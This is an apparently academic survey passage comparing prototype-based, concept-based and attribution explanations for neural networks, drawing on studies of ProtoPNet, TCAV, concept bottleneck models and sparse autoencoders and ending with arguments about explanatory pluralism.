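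### Similar to the network but not to people

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it gives two image patches a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to a person. They found exceptions in both directions.

In one experiment, researchers added noise to photos that ProtoPNet had classified correctly. The noise was too faint for people to see and was designed to move a match to the wrong part of the bird. A prototype of a head, which had matched the bird's head, then matched its stomach with an even higher score. The network still identified the species correctly, but its explanation was now absurd.

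The other experiment used ordinary JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their training photos. After training, they compared compressed and original versions of test photos of these species. People can barely tell the two versions apart, but the similarity scores were much lower for the originals. The network had learned to treat compression, a spurious signal, as evidence of the species, yet its explanations still showed ordinary matches between parts of birds. Something similar could happen in a hospital if most of the scans showing a disease came from one machine.

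Hoffmann and colleagues present these results as a reason for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Noise and compression cause errors in neural networks of all kinds, and crafted noise can also distort heatmaps, so the experiments are not a reason to prefer feature attribution. Training on noisy and varied images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. The experiments do show that an explanation can be part of the model's computation and still not make sense to people.

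Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, made the same point more vividly with ProtoViT, a newer prototype network. They replaced each of its bird prototypes with the patch from a car photo that had the closest encoding, then fine-tuned the model. The best version still identified 200 bird species with 85.7% accuracy, down from 87.2%. The smallest version's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the main reason for identifying a least auklet, a small seabird, was that its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

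The attack requires full access to the model, and no honest developer would carry it out, but the experiment also shows how unaltered models can mislead users. The network compares lists of numbers, and a patch of a car can produce a list close enough to that of a bird's eye to replace it. Bird prototypes seem to make sense, so a user may assume that the network relies on the same resemblance they see. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. They also showed that someone who controls the training can make a prototype network's explanations hide the real reason for an output.

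Matched patches can look unlike their prototypes partly because training rewards a network for telling classes apart, which it can do without close resemblance. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found that a prototype network called TesNet could sort photos into seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves with about 88% accuracy using only one prototype per group, even though the matched patches hardly resembled the prototypes. A fox only has to be closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if it isn't much like any of them.

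### How people rate prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues also ran a large study of how people judge prototypes. They tested six prototype networks on photos of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. For comparison, they added ACE, a method that extracts recurring patches from a dataset without classifying anything. Participants were online workers who had passed a qualifying test. The researchers mostly had them choose between two options because people interpret rating scales differently, which they saw as a weakness of an earlier study, HIVE.

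In the first task, participants saw prototypes from two methods and chose the one that marked a more relevant and identifiable part of the animal or car. They judged 1,104 pairs. Participants had to choose one even when both prototypes were bad, so a second version with 1,304 new pairs also allowed the answers "both" and "none".

In another task, participants saw a prototype beside the patch it had matched in a new photo and judged whether the two showed the same thing. This task also had both versions, with 1,156 and 1,984 pairs. In the final task, participants saw the ten strongest matches for a photo and guessed which class the network had chosen. This task used 607 photos.

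| Method | Preferred as clearer | Acceptably clear | Match looks similar | Network's choice guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73% | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 64% | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 52% | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 47% | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| SPARROW | 39% | 52% | 37% | 85% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38% | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| ACE | 38% | 53% | 31% | not tested |

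The quality of the prototypes depends on the method. People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes, but only about two thirds of ProtoPNet's and half of SPARROW's. TesNet forces the prototypes of each class to be as different from one another as possible, which may help. Two later models, SPARROW and Deformable ProtoPNet, did worse than the original ProtoPNet on both clarity and similarity.

The similarity results are more troubling, because no method reached 50%. A user of TesNet would usually see a clear picture of a beak, for example, but more than half the time the matched patch of their own photo wouldn't look like it. This is worse than a vague prototype, because these methods explain a prediction by the resemblance between the prototype and the patch.

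The high scores for guessing the network's choice are less impressive than they look. Each match came with a class number and a confidence level, so participants could have added up the evidence without looking closely at the pictures. The researchers also used only photos for which the ten strongest prototypes reproduced the network's choice. ProtoPool, which shares each prototype among several classes, rarely met this condition. On the bird photos, 12% of its decisions stayed the same when it used only ten prototypes, and 39% when it used 100 of its 202.

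### What a short list leaves out

An explanation with only a few prototypes can also mislead people when every match looks convincing. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented network that distinguishes royal penguins from emperor penguins. In one photo, the strongest match is a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. The matches with emperor penguins are weak, and "royal" scores 115 points to 47 for "emperor".

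In another photo, the royal beak again scores 8, but an emperor's beak scores 6 and an emperor's yellow neck patch scores 7, and "emperor" wins by 137 to 115. An explanation that shows only the strongest prototype will show the royal beak for both photos, even though the model labels the second one "emperor".

Soria and colleagues propose listing enough similarities to guarantee the label. Because the distances between prototypes are fixed, a patch very close to one prototype can't also be close to one far from it. Each similarity on the list therefore limits what the missing ones could be. The list is complete when the predicted species would win even if the missing similarities took the least favourable values still possible. *Beyond $L_2$* extends the method to prototype networks that measure similarity in other ways.

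A guarantee of this kind may require a long list of prototypes. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) found that an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active for each bird photo, meaning that their similarity scores were more than a tenth of the highest score for that photo. Most of these probably matter little, since Davoodi and colleagues found that the ten strongest were enough to reproduce most of ProtoPNet's decisions. But removing prototypes that seemed to show only background reduced accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, which suggests that the network made some use of them.

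### Attempts at repair

PIP-Net, a successor to ProtoPNet, uses far fewer prototypes. It trains on two altered versions of each photo and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype, so that changes in colour or position matter less. Its prototypes can count for a species but not against it. In tests by Schlinge and colleagues, PIP-Net had 68 active prototypes per bird photo and was more accurate than ProtoPNet, at 74.0% against 70.2%. Both accuracy figures are lower than in the original publications, partly because the tests used a common set-up to make the comparison fair.

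PIP-Net has no projection stage, so the car attack doesn't work on it. However, its prototypes tended to cover several parts of a bird, as the other networks' prototypes did. People could often guess what a prototype meant from one picture, but the guess didn't fit a patch that the prototype had matched in another photo.

Other researchers try to make each prototype's meaning clearer. In *This Looks Like Those*, Rudin's group showed several patches for the hummingbird's throat prototype, which makes it easier to notice when a prototype mixes different features. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users can sort a mixed prototype's patches into two groups, and the method splits the prototype accordingly. LucidPPN separates colour from shape, so users can tell which of them made a red throat match. According to *OPAL* (2026), LucidPPN's weakness is that it relies on another model to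 find the parts of the bird.

Rudin's group has also made it easier to remove bad prototypes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, a method based on the observation that many different sets of final weights are almost equally accurate. It keeps the encoder and the prototypes fixed and describes a large range of these sets mathematically. When a user deletes a prototype, the software finds a set that gives that prototype zero weight, or warns that there isn't one. This takes seconds, whereas retraining the network can take days.

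To test the method, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photos of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They then asked 31 people recruited online to delete every prototype that focused on a square. On average, participants removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, including two minutes of computing time, and the model's accuracy fell by half a percentage point. An earlier method needed 94 minutes of computing time to make the same changes.

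The researchers also used Proto-RSet on a skin cancer classifier. They cut its prototypes from 21 to 12, and its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software displayed a warning against deleting one more prototype that looked irrelevant, and when they deleted it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Donnelly and colleagues see this as a sign that the warning works. It could also mean that much of the classifier's accuracy came from a spurious signal, and a doctor would want to know whether it did before relying on the model.

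People could remove the coloured squares because they could see them in the prototypes. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, nothing in the pictures showed that compression mattered, so a user wouldn't have known which prototypes to delete. Donnelly and colleagues list that objection among the existing concerns about ProtoPNet and leave it to be solved in future versions.

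## The case for concepts

A concept-based explanation names the property that mattered, which a user shown only a matched patch has to guess. It is hard to connect that name to the numbers inside a network. TCAV tests a trained network for a concept that a person has chosen. A concept bottleneck model learns a fixed list of concepts during training, and a sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into parts that are named afterwards.

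### TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to answer questions such as whether stripes matter to the output "zebra". The user collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos. The software runs both sets through the network and records each photo's activations at one layer. It then fits a linear classifier, a flat boundary that separates the striped photos from the random ones as well as possible. The concept activation vector v has length 1 and is perpendicular to this boundary. Moving a photo's activations along v makes them more like those of a striped photo.

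Next, the software takes a photo x of a zebra and computes the gradient of the zebra score h with respect to the layer's activations a(x). The dot product of this gradient with v is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move towards "striped":

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, the gradient for one photo is (2, −1) and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = +0.4. A small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score, so this photo counts as positive. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos that count as positive. If 85 out of 100 do, the TCAV score is 0.85. A photo with S = +0.4 counts the same as one with S = +40, so TCAV measures how consistently stripes push the output towards "zebra", but not how strongly.

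Even photos with nothing in common produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos, and reject a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer, this test removed a high score for "dotted" on zebras. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and arms for dumbbells, and the dumbbell test needed only 30 photos of each concept. "Female" was highly relevant to the output "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

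Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give this sign less weight. TCAV can't make that change because it only measures the network.

### Concept bottleneck models

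In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) made the concepts part of the model so that people could change them. The first part of the network, g, scores the input x for a list of concepts. The second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to predict its concept. The training data must label the concepts as well as the answers.

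Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical signs of arthritis such as bone spurs, and on photos of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, f learns from the concepts that g predicts. The joint version trains both parts together to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error. A larger λ gives the concepts more weight.

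| Model | Birds misidentified | Error in X-ray grade (scale 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

On X-rays, the bottleneck cost nothing in accuracy. On birds, it cost between two and seven percentage points.

The main attraction is that an expert can correct the concepts a model predicts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change its score, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in the simulation, although most of the replacement values came from a single radiologist's reading.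 Corrections also improved the bird results, but that simulation assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. With all ten signs corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because f had learned from true concepts. Correcting a joint model with a very small λ made it slightly worse. Its neurons no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

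Koh and colleagues also found that building concepts into a model works better than looking for them later. Linear classifiers like TCAV's, applied to the standard network, got 9.3% of bird attributes wrong, about three times the error of the bottleneck models. In another experiment, each species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a wing colour, so the background is less useful for predicting wing colour than for predicting species. Koh and colleagues caution that a different set of concepts might not give this protection.

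### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV and bottleneck models can only find concepts that somebody has thought of. A large language model probably uses many concepts that nobody has listed, and its individual neurons are a poor guide to them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. This can work if only a few of the concepts are present at once.

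A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It approximates the activations x as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where d_i is the direction of component i, f_i(x) is how active that component is and b is a constant. The encoder computes each f_i(x) as a weighted sum of the activations and sets negative results to zero. The decoder then adds the directions back together. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises the total activity, so that only a few components are active for any piece of text. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on eight billion samples of activations, without any labels, and divided the activity of 512 neurons among 4,096 components.

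The components have no names, so a person reads the passages that activate each one and looks for a pattern. One component seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the text where this component was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. Setting the component to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model write Arabic.

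Thousands of components are too many to name by hand, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic procedure. A language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a component and writes a short description. A second copy of the model uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages, half of which activate the component, do so. The component's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

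### Why advocates prefer concepts

The basic argument for concept-based explanations is that they use the vocabulary people use. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can process pixels, graphs or fragments of words equally well, whereas people communicate in meaningful, higher-level ideas.

Concepts also let users test a hypothesis about a whole class. Kim and colleagues imagine two heatmaps of cats, one with brighter ears. To judge how much ears matter to the output "cat", a user would have to look through many heatmaps and form an impression. TCAV gives a single number with a significance test. In a trial using photos with captions written on them, it tracked what the networks relied on better than people reading heatmaps did. Users can test any concept they can illustrate, including one that was never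 a label in the training data.

Experts also need this shared vocabulary to correct a model. A radiologist can tell a model that the knee has a bone spur, but can't usefully tell it that a particular pixel should have mattered less. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that experts can supply such facts as hints before the model makes a mistake.

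Sparse autoencoders can also find concepts that researchers didn't expect. Bricken and colleagues found three components for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that the strings it responded to decoded into ordinary text. Someone listing concepts in advance would be unlikely to include that distinction.

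One practical objection to bottleneck models is that concept labels are expensive. Koh and colleagues reply that the labels can reduce the number of training cases needed. On X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard network trained on all of it. A doctor who is already examining a scan can note a few signs with little extra work.

All of this assumes that the "bone spur" score measures bone spurs, and most criticism of concept-based methods is about whether such scores measure the concepts they are named after.

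### Leakage

A concept score is usually a number on a continuous scale, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a bird classifier tends to score "red crest" at 0.93 for cardinals and 0.91 for another crested species. A user would read both as "yes", but f could use the small difference to tell the species apart. This is called leakage, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes as extra structure in the scores. The paper warns that leakage makes the model's reasoning hard for the people overseeing it to understand.

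Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells us about B. Let C_i be the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i the model's version of it and Y the label. There is leakage about the label when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In the example, the model's score for "red crest" would contain more information about the species than the crest itself does. Leakage between concepts has the same form, with another concept C_j in place of Y.

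*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post hoc methods and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. One symptom of this problem is that a model predicts more accurately than the true concepts alone allow, which means its learned concepts carry extra information. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting the concepts in such a model can make it less accurate, because the correction overwrites that information.

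The most direct remedy for leakage is to round every concept to yes or no before predicting the label, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised bottleneck. However, a leakage score near zero does not guarantee that the concepts explain the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage about the label of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations, and only 0.002 for a design called ECBM, which predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

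Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage, arguing that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model recognising reptiles without the concept "scales" must either get the information some other way or make mistakes. An independent bottleneck model using only 22 of the bird attributes identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A leaky model with 500 extra unnamed neurons reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

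The leaky model also responded properly to corrections, because its training included a penalty for getting the label wrong after all the concepts had been set to their true values. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the independent model did. Without the penalty, they shared only 2.0.

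This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the output. Together, 500 small weights can have a large effect, and something outside the 22 concepts must account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that no model can explain itself fully with an incomplete list of concepts. The second claim seems too strong. A bottleneck model without leakage computes its label only from the listed concepts, so they account for the whole computation, even when the label is wrong. A developer who allows leakage gains accuracy but loses that guarantee.

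The two types of leakage should also be treated differently. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that controlled leakage about the label can help when concepts are missing, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. If the score for "red crest" also encodes the shape of the beak, the explanation misinforms the user about that concept, which is worse than leaving some concepts out.

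### Where the concepts come from

TCAV needs photos that illustrate each concept, and the choice of photos affects the result. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used two datasets with labelled objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain one network that sorts photos into 365 types of scene.

Concept-based explanations can change with the dataset used to produce them. One simple method predicts a network's output from the objects in a photo. With the ADE20k dataset, its leading concepts for an ice hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". NetDissect, a method that names individual neurons, gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons tested, depending on the dataset. It named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

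For TCAV, they computed directions for 32 concepts with each dataset. The directions detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Two such different directions might still give similar TCAV scores, which depend only on signs, but this is not guaranteed. TCAV's significance test would not reveal the problem, because it varies the random photos but keeps the concept photos the same.

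Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is how often objects occur in each dataset. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend concept photos that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few suitable datasets exist.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks recognise the concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network detects those objects first. If so, they should be easier to learn than bathrooms. They measured how easily each was learned using average precision, adjusted so that common and rare categories are comparable. The median was 7.6% for the objects and other concepts, but 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five of its main concepts, which ranged from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. For birds, the median was 2.3% for attributes and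 65.9% for species.

These figures come from linear classifiers on a general-purpose image network. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, which were trained to predict bird attributes, got about 97% of them right, though on a more lenient measure. The finding is therefore a bigger problem for post hoc methods, which depend on whatever the network happens to have learned.

Some newer bottleneck models avoid hand labelling by getting their concepts from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. A language model generates a list of concepts, and CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, scores every photo for each concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that these scores are only as reliable as CLIP and may not reflect what is in a particular image. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that such models still tend to be less accurate than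 ordinary networks, which implies that their concept lists are incomplete. They also need concepts that people can put into words and a foundation model that covers the field. Both are easier to find for garden birds than for an unusual type of medical scan.

### Correlated concepts

Concepts that occur together are hard to separate. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because chief executives wear suits. A high TCAV score for "CEO" could therefore mean that the model is responding to clothing. To separate closely related concepts, they train the linear classifier on one against the others, such as stripes against dots and mesh, instead of against random photos. This helps only if the user has thought of the competing concept.

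Hard-to-learn concepts can be prominent in explanations, and Ramaswamy and colleagues see this as a sign that the methods sometimes pick up correlations instead of causes. They suggest generating images with and without a concept and comparing the outputs. Bjøru and colleagues develop a similar idea for classifiers of face photos. For a photo that lacks a concept and doesn't get a certain label, they calculate the probability that adding the concept would have produced the label.

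The calculation uses a causal model of which concepts influence which others. For example, age affects both hair colour and wrinkles, so making a face older should change both, while dyeing the hair should not change the wrinkles. This gives "what if" questions a clear meaning, but someone has to supply the causal model, and a mistake in it will carry over into the explanation.

An explanation can correctly describe what causes a model's prediction without describing what causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis without causing it. Lowering the model's score for swelling could reduce the predicted arthritis grade, but treating the patient's swelling might do nothing for the arthritis.

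### How many concepts people can use

Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 concepts, and NetDissect uses 1,197. To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers with little knowledge of machine learning. Each saw ten photos with explanations for four types of scene. Participants in three groups ticked the concepts present in each photo from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and the software used their answers to calculate a score for each scene. A fourth group saw example photos of each scene instead. Everyone then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted.

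| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 seconds | not tested | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of the highest-scoring scene. People shown 32 concepts missed more than 40% of the concepts present, and all three concept groups did only slightly better than the group shown examples. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so this small advantage is weak evidence that concepts work better than examples. The researchers also used only photos for which the explanation gave the same answer as the network, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

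Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants how long an explanation should be, given that longer ones were more often correct. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend a maximum of 32, though they expect that developers debugging a model might accept more.

A designer can easily shorten the list of concepts on the screen, but the model may still be using the ones left out, as in the bird explanation from *VLG-CBM*. The limit on how many concepts people can read is therefore a reason to train models that need only a few. But a shorter list is more likely to be incomplete, and incomplete lists cause the leakage problem.

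### Can we trust the names of components?

Sparse autoencoders produce far more components than anyone could read. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes their supporters' hope for a complete list of a model's components, which could guarantee that the model won't behave dangerously. Later tests suggest that such a list is a long way off.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the right components. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions and trained four types of autoencoder to find them. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best found 43%.

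In real language models, nobody knows the right components, so Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary sparse autoencoders against versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at detecting concepts and editing facts. With tens of thousands of components, some will match a concept by chance. The restricted versions could still learn in other ways, and fixing the directions completely made reconstruction much worse. Korznikov and colleagues regard their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

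The components also vary between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of components are shared when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. It also cites a finding that plain logistic regression detects known concepts better than the autoencoder does. The number of components that qualify for a name depends heavily on the naming rule. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), over 90% of the sampled components did not qualify.

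Bricken and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They trained a second language model from a different random start and found a component for Arabic script whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic-script component in the first model. When they shuffled the first model's weights and trained an autoencoder on it, they could make little sense of the components, except those that responded to a single word or fragment. The effects of switching components off are also informative, because the autoencoder's training did not use the model's outputs.

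*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, offers a way to reconcile these results by treating each name as a hypothesis. A few selected passages that fit the name are weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from testing near misses, such as passages that resemble Arabic script but shouldn't activate the component, and from checking that the name doesn't fit other components equally well.

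Changing a component and watching the output is a useful further test, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where editing a direction changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using. A component can therefore be useful for controlling a model even if its name is a poor explanation of what the model normally does.

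## The case that no kind of explanation is best

Pluralists, who hold that no kind of explanation is best, need to show that the best kind changes with the task or the audience. It isn't enough to show that all three kinds have serious weaknesses, though they do, because the least flawed kind would still be the best available.

### What it takes to refute dominance

Let V(A, t, a) be how well family A serves audience a on task t. Family A dominates family B if

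$$V(A,t,a) \ge V(B,t,a) \quad \text{for every task } t \text{ and audience } a$$

and A does strictly better at least once. A single case where B does better refutes the claim that A dominates B. One task where A beats B and another where B beats A show that neither dominates the other.

A concept-based explanation works best for the classifier that labels sepia photos "retro". A heatmap can't isolate a tint that covers the whole photo, and a prototype-based explanation that shows a matching patch leaves the user to guess whether the colour mattered, but the concept "sepia" identifies the reason. A heatmap works better if a classifier relies on a photographer's logo in the corner of the picture. It can highlight the logo, while a concept-based explanation can't include it unless somebody thought to add it as a concept or a method happened to extract it. Each kind of explanation is therefore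 worse than another in at least one of these cases.

Real comparisons are harder to interpret than these thought experiments because an experiment usually tests one or two methods from each family. If Grad-CAM loses to a prototype network, another kind of heatmap might still have won.

Refuting dominance also doesn't tell a developer much. A family that lost one case in a thousand would not dominate the others, but it would be a sensible default. The best default is the family with the highest weighted total

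$$\sum_{t,a} w(t,a)\,V(A,t,a)$$

where the weight w(t, a) reflects how often a case comes up and how much it matters. Pluralists who want to rule out a best default, and not just dominance, have to show that different families win under different reasonable weights.

### Explanations as answers to questions

One argument for pluralism comes from the philosophy of science. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* and the chapter after it, Bas van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Which question someone is asking depends on the fact they want explained, the alternatives they are contrasting it with, and the kind of reason they are looking for. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" is a good answer if they want a mechanism, and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" is a good answer if they want a purpose.

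The contrast matters for the bird classifier too. If a user asks why it chose "northern cardinal" rather than "blue jay", the answer is probably the red colour, because both birds have crests. If they ask why it didn't choose "summer tanager", another red bird, the answer is probably the crest.

Van Fraassen argues that a good answer favours the fact over its alternatives, and that it can do so even while making the fact less likely. In one of his examples, ten of a thousand possibilities start with a probability of 0.099 each. After the answer, one of those ten has a probability of 0.090, and the other 999 possibilities have about 0.001 each. That possibility is slightly less probable than before, but it is now much more probable than any other. An ordinary heatmap for "cardinal" can miss such reasons because it is based on the score for that species alone, not on its lead over other species.

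However, developers can build a contrast into any of the three families, for example by computing a heatmap for the difference between two species' scores. The families differ more in the kind of reason they give, which can be a location, a resemblance or a named property.

Similar ideas reached explainable AI through the social sciences. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, cite Miller (2019) for the view that an explanation is mainly an answer to a why-question. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) says that people expect a selection of causes rather than a complete list, and that they explain things to one another in conversation. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) concludes that no single answer from an automated system is certain to work as an explanation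 for everyone.

Vlases and Morrison turned the argument into premises and a conclusion in August 2026:

- An AI model is a function from inputs to outputs.
- An explanation technique takes an input and a model and returns an explanation.
- Different techniques may answer structurally different questions.
- At any moment, a user's uncertainty has a specific state, ω.
- Therefore, only a subset of techniques can resolve a given uncertainty.

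Because ω includes both the user's purpose and the gap in their understanding, two people can ask the same question about the same output and need different explanations.

The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a best default. Suppose a heatmap or a concept list would satisfy Ann, a prototype or a concept list would satisfy Ben, and only a concept list would satisfy Cara. The set of adequate techniques differs for each person, but concept lists are in all three sets. To rule this out, Vlases and Morrison would need to show that no single technique belongs to E\*(ω), the set of adequate techniques, for every ω. They assert that each technique is relevant only to a narrow set of questions, which would come close to showing this. But their premise is only that techniques *may* answer different questions, and they call for further research on it.

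Some evidence supports the stronger claim. Given the results of Bilodeau and colleagues, a bank that gave every applicant SHAP values would help those who asked why they scored below average but could mislead those who asked what to change.

However, this example covers only one method, and each family contains many. The plain gradient is also a feature attribution, and it can answer the second question if the change is small enough. Among concept-based methods, TCAV describes a whole class of photos, while a bottleneck model explains a single prediction. A developer who commits to one family can therefore answer several kinds of question. The argument from questions is a good reason to doubt that any single technique is enough, but a weaker reason to doubt that one family could be.

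### The no free lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a mathematical argument. They show that eight popular methods all do a version of what LIME does, which is to fit a simple model g to the black box f around one input x₀. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average error:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

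Here G is the set of allowed simple models, in this case weighted sums. The random change to the input is ξ, and its distribution, Z, defines the neighbourhood. The function ℓ measures the error. The eight methods differ only in their neighbourhood and their measure of error.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous data) | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
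| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The input plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The input multiplied by a number very close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Copies with random features set to zero, mostly close to the original | Outputs |
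| KernelSHAP (SHAP by LIME's procedure) | Copies with random features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature removed | Changes in output |

Their "no free lunch" theorem is about using an explanation outside its neighbourhood. Each simple model in G has a largest error across all inputs, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these largest errors. The theorem states that, however accurate g\* is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G).

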